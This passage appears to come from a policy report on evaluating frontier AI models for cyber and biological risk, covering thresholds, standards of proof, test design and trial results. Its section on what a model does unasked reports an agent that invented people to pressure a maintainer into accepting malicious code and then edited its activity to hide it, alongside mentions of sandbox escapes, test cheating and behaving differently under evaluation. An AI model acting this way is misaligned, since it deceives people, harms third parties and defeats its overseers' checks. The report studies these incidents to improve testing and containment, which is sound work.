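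A fixed reference date avoids this. Measured against 2023, the second model adds $40 million and fails the reviewer's test. All three companies use a fixed reference somewhere in their frameworks, but the references differ. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for new chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so Anthropic's baseline can include help from a model that capable, while the other two exclude it. The same new model would therefore tend to show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline.

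A fixed date gets harder to use as time passes, because testers in 2026 would have to find participants and somehow keep them from using anything newer than 2021. Reviewers also can't use a fixed date to judge what a restriction would achieve. If a rival's model already gives the hospital gang the same help for free, keeping this one off the market protects very few hospitals.

The companies have left themselves room to argue this. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer would help set the standard. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when it thinks its own contribution is small. If a decision to go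 ahead relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models as one factor in its ordinary review.

A reviewer should ask for both figures. In the invented case, the $60 million a year measures how dangerous this kind of model has become, and the $20 million measures what this release would change.

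### Thresholds based on computing power

A threshold specifies when the threat model calls for action. The simplest kind is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the 10²⁶ figure from the revoked 2023 order reappears in a proposed federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, while the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but fall below the American figure.

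Compute is very predictable, and it is hard to hide because it depends on expensive hardware. But De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that it can only screen models for further attention. Developers can keep a training run just below the threshold. Better algorithms produce more skill from the same compute, and further training that uses little compute can add dangerous skills. For example, a company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then teach it to hack with a small amount of practice on security exercises, and the total might still be below a threshold of 10²⁶.

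Company frameworks handle this better. OpenAI's covers updates and smaller derived models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and changes such as publishing a model's weights. Google DeepMind checks later versions of a model for material increases in performance and may then repeat the full assessment.

OpenAI has also proposed a measure somewhere between compute and dangerous skills. In December 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders suggested common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements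 from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is also of limited use to a national security reviewer because it doesn't distinguish skill in chemistry from skill in poetry.

### Thresholds based on capability

The frameworks of the three companies describe dangerous abilities directly.

| Company | Chemical and biological thresholds | Cyber thresholds |
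|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without a person when connected to the right equipment | High: automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: without human help, finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
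| Anthropic | Non-novel: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Novel: takes the place of scarce specialists in developing a new one | None |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 (also covers nuclear and radiological threats): helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers significant harm | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

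OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and during development too if the model reaches Critical. OpenAI's definitions mostly describe tasks, so a test can come fairly close to them. Google DeepMind's definitions describe expected harm, the result of the formula above, so its staff also have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, which a high score on a hacking test can't settle. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what a government cares about, but it leaves more to judgement.

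Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public after the model found many software flaws. Anthropic says its policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns elsewhere. A reviewer of one of its models would have to ask which standard applied to the cyber results.

Published levels show outsiders what a company is worried about and roughly what it will do, but nobody can predict from them which score will count as crossing the line. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that the framework doesn't discuss its capability tests in detail. Anthropic admits that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. It stopped relying on predefined tests in 2024, partly because they could miss new risks or give a false alarm, and because its most accurate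 tests kept changing. Those are good reasons, but a company that chooses its tests late can also choose convenient ones. It can reduce the suspicion that it has done so by fixing in advance the claim it will test, even if the tests change.

Developers also revise the levels. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as well. Any finding that a model is "below High" should therefore give the version and date of the definition used.

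### Classified benchmarks

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is based on ability, like the company levels, but the government keeps the threshold secret. Secrecy lets the NSA include techniques it has seen foreign agencies use, which no company could put in a public framework. The NSA could also raise or lower the threshold as defences change, without revealing its reasons to those agencies.

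This leaves developers uncertain. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review its model. She points to export controls, under which the United States has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI models, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests. This seems sensible, since a company would at least know to expect a review and the test questions would stay secret. The benchmark would still miss dangers outside cyber operations.

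### Who has to prove what

Even with a precise threshold, reviewers need a default for when the evidence is incomplete. Under a "rule in" standard, they treat the model as below the threshold until someone proves that it has the ability. Under a "rule out" standard, they treat it as above the threshold until someone proves that it lacks the ability.

Suppose the threshold is 40%, and testers with the hospital gang's skills use the new model against the simulated network ten times and take control of the servers three times.

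Under rule in, the developer can release the model without extra limits. The group would expect three successes in ten with its existing tools, so nobody has shown that the model adds anything. Under rule out, the developer has to hold the model back or add safeguards. A model that raised the success rate to 40% would still produce three or fewer successes in ten attempts about 38% of the time, so the model could still be dangerous.

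More attempts would help. If the testers succeeded 30 times in 100, the success rate would be the same, but a model at the 40% threshold would score that low only about 2.5% of the time. Many reviewers would accept that as enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold. But a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance. Real attackers may have better software around the model or spend longer learning to use it, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what its models can do.

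The choice between the two standards should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Restricting a model makes sense when the probability that it has the ability is greater than the cost of the restriction divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a month's delay costs $10 million, including losses from flaws that defenders fail to find without the model. If the delay would prevent $1 billion of harm from a capable model, any probability above 1% justifies it. This is close to a rule-out standard, which suits biological weapons and open-weight releases because nobody can undo a mistake. If the delay would prevent only $12.5 million of harm, the reviewer should be more than 80% sure that the model has the ability before insisting on it. A standard close to rule-in is then reasonable, especially if the developer can add safeguards quickly after the first sign of trouble.

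OpenAI applied a rule-out standard on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after early tests of its unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical cyber level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all the model's work as an agent. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have started the stricter controls 25 days later.

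Google DeepMind builds in a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to warn its staff before a model reaches a critical level. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold. This may be a fair correction if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

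Ruling out dangerous capabilities gets harder as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to establish with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. To rely less on that judgement, it chose to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If every new model fails a rule-out test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the release decision has to rest on the safeguards.

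The parties should write down their chosen standard before the first test. If they wait and the model succeeds three times in ten, the developer has an obvious reason to prefer rule in, and a nervous official has as much reason to prefer rule out. Executive Order 14409 doesn't state how sure the NSA's director must be before designating a model, so a developer that takes part in the review should ask.

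## Testing cyber capability: what each kind of result can support

Once a developer and a reviewer have agreed on a claim and a standard of proof, they need evidence about the claim. In cyber operations, this evidence ranges from quiz scores to records of real attacks. A quiz takes minutes but reveals little about danger, while the record of a real attack comes too late to protect the victim. Most release decisions therefore depend on tests between these extremes, and it is easy to read too much into their results.

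### Questions and isolated exercises

The weakest evidence comes from questions about hacking, such as which programming mistake lets an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. A high score suggests that the model has the background knowledge, but doesn't show that it can break into anything. The model may also have seen the answers in training, which testers can prevent by writing new questions and keeping them secret. CAISI named two of the nine benchmarks it used on DeepSeek V4 Pro as held out in this way, but one consists of abstract puzzles and the other of software engineering tasks, rather than hacking questions. A low score gives little reassurance, because a model with internet access can look up what it doesn't know.

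Isolated exercises are better because they leave little doubt about whether the model succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. UK AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70, of which 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 suit people with more than ten years in the field. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

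A success on an isolated exercise supports the claim that the model has a particular skill, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. It is weak evidence that the model can combine its skills into an attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model completes each step 96% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. The whole attack would work only 27% of the time (0.96³²). If the model improved to 99% on each step, a change that would hardly show up on isolated exercises, the attack would work about 72% of the time. Real models can often retry a step, so this is only a rough guide. *CyScenarioBench*, from the outside security evaluator Irregular, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

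Isolated exercises are also becoming too easy, and a near-perfect score on them establishes only a minimum for a model's ability. UK AISI uses these exercises to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024; three months earlier it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the tasks could no longer be used to measure by how much. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

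Results about people who use AI go out of date quickly too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused exercises from an earlier RAND trial. In that trial, access to the leading chatbots of August 2025 made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises within the eight-hour limit. In 2026 the researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the people overseeing it did little more than restart it when it got stuck. The model and the tools had both changed, so the study can't show which mattered more. But a reviewer who relied on the 2025 trial in a 2026 release decision would have badly underestimated what a novice could do.

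### The Last Ones, a simulated network attack

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. UK AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in each attempt.

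In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A completed attack is stronger evidence than a set of solved exercises, because the model has to plan, recover from mistakes and use what it learns on one computer to break into the next. But nobody was defending this network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

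Unfinished attacks are harder to interpret. A model that stalls after step 17 may lack the hacking skill for step 18, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to a reviewer because an attacker might be able to fix a planning problem with better software around the model.

### CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That left 11 days to warn defenders before anyone could download the model.

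The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Tabbit's second-hand summary, *In a scoped cyber assessment it beat GLM-5.2, but ACE was 0/41* (2026), gives the conditions and results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which involved V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never achieved ACE, which normally stands for arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker likes. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished one attempt in ten. The full prompts and tools are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

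The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* fairly emphasises the model's distance from the leading American models on exploits, but Kimi K3's single finished attack also deserves attention. No model had finished one until April, and by July a model whose weights were about to become public had done so. The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work. The model scored zero on ACE with the institutes' tools and budget, but once other people have the weights, they can keep improving the tools indefinitely.

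The two institutes have also tested other open-weight models separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI found the same on its short tasks, but on The Last Ones GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare for open-weight models with the same abilities. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

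### Zero Energy, a harder range

UK AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for ordinary staff, administrators and researchers. The institute spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted attack route, so a model had to find its own way to the research systems' main administrator account.

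Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Because such predictions can be wrong, a developer that plans to rely on a hard test for a year should have another one ready.

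The result has several limits. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The testers had to switch off a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory because of technical problems. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without the further attacks that should have been necessary. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*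 also reports his view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluation of the same model, found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but had no success against "fully hardened" targets. The two evaluations appear to conflict because evaluators apparently use "hardened" for different levels of defence. Irregular also scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score for finding and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy barely tested evasion because nobody was watching the network. Together, the two evaluations support the claim that GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-built network when nobody responds, but they don't show that it can do so while a security team is trying to stop it.

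The ambiguity also affects the threshold. To count towards OpenAI's Critical level, a new kind of attack has to work against hardened targets. The Astra models did something close to this on Zero Energy. Whether that counts depends on how much protection makes a target "hardened". It would help if the parties agreed on this before the test.

### How much ten attempts can show

A few attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. These intervals are calculated from the published counts.

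| Range and model | Finished attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

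The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and the older one finished 3 of 10, but this difference could easily be luck. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, and researchers commonly want less than 5%. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range that the older one had failed to solve, which makes a real improvement more likely. To tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable reliability, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version. At $85 each, all 84 would cost about $7,100, which is very little to spend to help avoid a wrong decision about a major release.

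A total failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker may also get many attempts. Someone with a 30% chance on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, as long as the failures don't alert the defender.

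These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which testers have to ensure. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target. If testers don't reset the target, a later success may depend partly on an earlier attempt. The Astra models succeeded in all 23 attempts on Zero Energy, but every attempt used the same faulty router settings.

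### Flaws in real software, and real attacks

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there, so evidence from real software is in some ways more convincing. Mozilla's 271 fixes came from code that people use every day. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks also scanned more than 130 of its products with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It then published 26 entries for the public catalogue of software flaws, covering 75 issues, compared with fewer than five entries in a typical month.

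These results show that models find flaws that experienced engineers have missed. They are poor measures of how much better one model is than another, because the number of flaws found also depends on how much code the company searched, how long it searched and how many flaws the code contained. Palo Alto Networks used three models, so its 26 entries can't all count as evidence about Mythos Preview. The company also had its own source code and engineers who knew the products, which an outside attacker might lack.

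A complete attack on a real system is stronger evidence than a list of flaws. AISI had models look for ways to exploit a misconfiguration in a cloud system. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. A single success like this supports the claim that the model can carry out such an attack, but it can't show how often the model would succeed, especially if the testers report only their best example.

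Actual criminal use is the best evidence that criminals can use AI. The criminal exploit that Google found in May showed that the threat was real without a simulation. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Unlike laboratory tests, such incidents can establish whether an attacker is willing to use AI.

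Evidence from real attacks is much less useful for a decision about a particular model. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and "AI-assisted" could mean that AI wrote one email or ran the whole operation. A lack of known attacks is also weak evidence, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months, and nobody outside the developer's circle could have used an unreleased model in an attack.

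### Why a failed test may mean little

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. A success shows that the model can do the task, even if testers put in little effort, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do the task with the budget, tools and instructions it had.

For example, UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control machinery. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed it in April. As AISI pointed out, this was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

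The computing budget often makes a large difference to test scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave the models many more tokens than usual, summaries of their earlier work so they could continue long tasks, and repeated chances to submit an answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points.

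The cyber results were closer to those on FrontierMath. On capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The scores at those limits are probably too low. Newer models also tend to gain more from a large token budget, so a test with a small one can hide much of the progress between an old model and a new one. UK AISI keeps its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

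McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows how the score rises with the budget. A reviewer can then use the part of the curve that fits the threat model, such as the high end for a foreign intelligence service or the low end for a criminal with little money. However, a median success on Zero Energy costs $168 in tokens, which wouldn't deter many criminals.

Test results also depend on the model's tools and feedback. A model that can run code and read the error messages will usually find more flaws than one that can only describe an attack. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. An attacker normally finds out whether a stolen password works, so a cyber test that withholds such feedback may be unrealistically hard.

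Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. If a classifier blocks half the requests, a low score could reflect the model's limited ability, the classifier's strictness, or both. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. With a closed model, the developer has to switch off the classifiers for the testers.

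Even a well-funded test may not measure how much a model would help a human attacker. UK AISI did not measure this for the Astra models on Zero Energy. A model that fails by itself might still help a skilled hacker who can correct its mistakes. If the agreed claim is about what people can do with the model, some of the tests need to include people.

A report that a model lacks an ability should state the exact version of the model, the test budget, whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the tools available, which safeguards were active, the number of attempts and any human help. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

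### What a model does unasked

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to. A model may also do something harmful that nobody asked for, which requires separate evidence. UK AISI got such evidence by accident in July 2026, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond the test and affected the real internet. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

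In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent was trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

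Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol involved such actions. These counts aren't reliable estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. But other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

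The difference between what a model can do and what it does without being asked affects the release decision. Giving access only to vetted companies helps if the danger is that criminals will misuse the model. It helps much less if the model might attack a third party while working for one of those companies, so the reviewer would also need to see controls on the model's actions.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. A model might hold back or be more careful than it would be with a customer, or it might be more reckless because it mistakes a real website for part of an exercise. UK AISI still doesn't know how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding the flag somewhere the testers left it by mistake, and CAISI has published lessons from such cases. Testers should therefore read the records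 of successful attempts as well as failed ones. They can also compare the model's behaviour in more and less realistic settings, although a model that behaves the same way in both may have recognised both as tests.

### Containing the test

UK AISI's incident was one of several in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, and Anthropic has also reported incidents. CyberScoop notes that in all these cases the agents were trying to solve a challenge. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas UK AISI had given its agents internet access, which they misused. An evaluation can therefore put outsiders at risk even if its sandbox works as designed.

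UK AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July through general monitoring, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. After the alert, the staff stopped every run within an hour. Based largely on the institute's account of what went wrong, a reviewer should require the following before a test of a highly capable model begins:

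- **Restricted internet access.** The tester should have to justify any connection to the outside. If the model needs particular tools, the tester can copy them in beforehand or allow only a short list of sites.
- **Live monitoring.** A person or program should watch the test as it runs and be able to block an action. Records that someone reads a week later can't protect anybody.
- **Clear limits in the instructions.** The model should know which systems it may attack, and that it must not contact real people or create outside accounts. UK AISI had not spelled this out. The technical barriers still have to work if the model ignores its instructions.
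- **A rehearsal.** The tester should check that the model can solve the task by the intended route and that the network has no unplanned openings. This would also have made the Zero Energy result easier to interpret.
- **A fresh start for every run.** Agents should not be able to find accounts, files or messages from earlier attempts.
- **An emergency plan.** Someone on duty needs the authority to stop all the runs at once, and a list of whom to tell. UK AISI had to contact GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, as well as the users its agent had approached.
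- **A search of earlier tests.** If one run goes wrong, the same thing may have happened before without anyone noticing.

These precautions can make a failed test weaker evidence. A real attacker would have the internet, so a model's failure without it is less reassuring than a failure with it, though a success is at least as convincing. A reviewer can therefore start with a closed network and ask for the model to be given more access only if it fails and the result of a further test would change the decision. UK AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

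## Testing biological, chemical and nuclear capability

In a cyber test, the model can attack a simulated network and testers can see whether it gets in. Testers can't check a model's instructions for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon this way, because building the weapon would be criminal and dangerous. They instead measure performance on a harmless task and argue that the result also applies to the harmful one. That argument is often the weakest part of the finding, so a reviewer should examine it closely.

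Physical skill matters much more in biological, chemical and nuclear work than in cyber operations. A model may write an exploit that is ready to run, but someone has to carry out laboratory instructions, notice when an experiment has failed and work out why. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that people can't learn these skills from a textbook alone. The best knowledge of what is dangerous is also often classified, especially for nuclear weapons, so an official who can tell whether a model's answer is right may not be free to explain why.

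Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that well-informed people still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, because there are so few past attacks to learn from.

### Questions and plans

The cheapest substitute is a set of questions written by experts. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 of them, mostly about troubleshooting experiments. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests in the model's system card.

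The test was hard, so a virologist who scored 22% may still be very good in a laboratory. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10.

Question sets used to be a convenient way to rule out danger. If a model knew less than specialists, a company could reasonably conclude that it would not replace them. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a senior author on the field's main laboratory trial argues that question sets can no longer do this because models now beat experts on most of them. A high score shows that a model has knowledge a weapon-maker might want, but not whether a particular person could use it.

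Testers can get closer to that question by giving the model to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were all on a computer and took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Specialists without AI had taken four of the eight tests, and the novices with models beat them on three of those.

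A large multiple can describe a small change. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the scores as about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were wrong even with models. Those rounded scores give a ratio of 3.4 rather than 4.16, so a reviewer should ask for the raw scores and how the researchers calculated the multiple. Only ten people did the written tests.

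Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Testing a model alone may therefore overstate how much it helps a novice. A more skilful user might also get more out of the model than novices do in a test.

In a planning task, participants write a plan for carrying out a harmful project, and specialists grade it. This covers more of the threat model than separate questions do. But nobody can carry out the plans to test them, so the result depends on the judgement of the graders, who may be few. A reviewer should ask whether the graders knew which plans came from participants who had access to AI.

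### The laboratory trial

Testers can measure physical skill by having people apply the techniques used in dangerous work to something harmless. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

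All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then gave them goals and safety rules but no laboratory instructions. The participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment by themselves.

The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

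Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The results for single tasks were a little more favourable to the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

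So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data also fit a moderate disadvantage or a large benefit. This analysis was post hoc (chosen after seeing the data), so it deserves less weight than the main result.

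### What the trial could rule out

The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points. With groups of 77 and 76, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the models are unlikely to have raised the completion rate by much more than 7 points. Experts had expected a much larger effect.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
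| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

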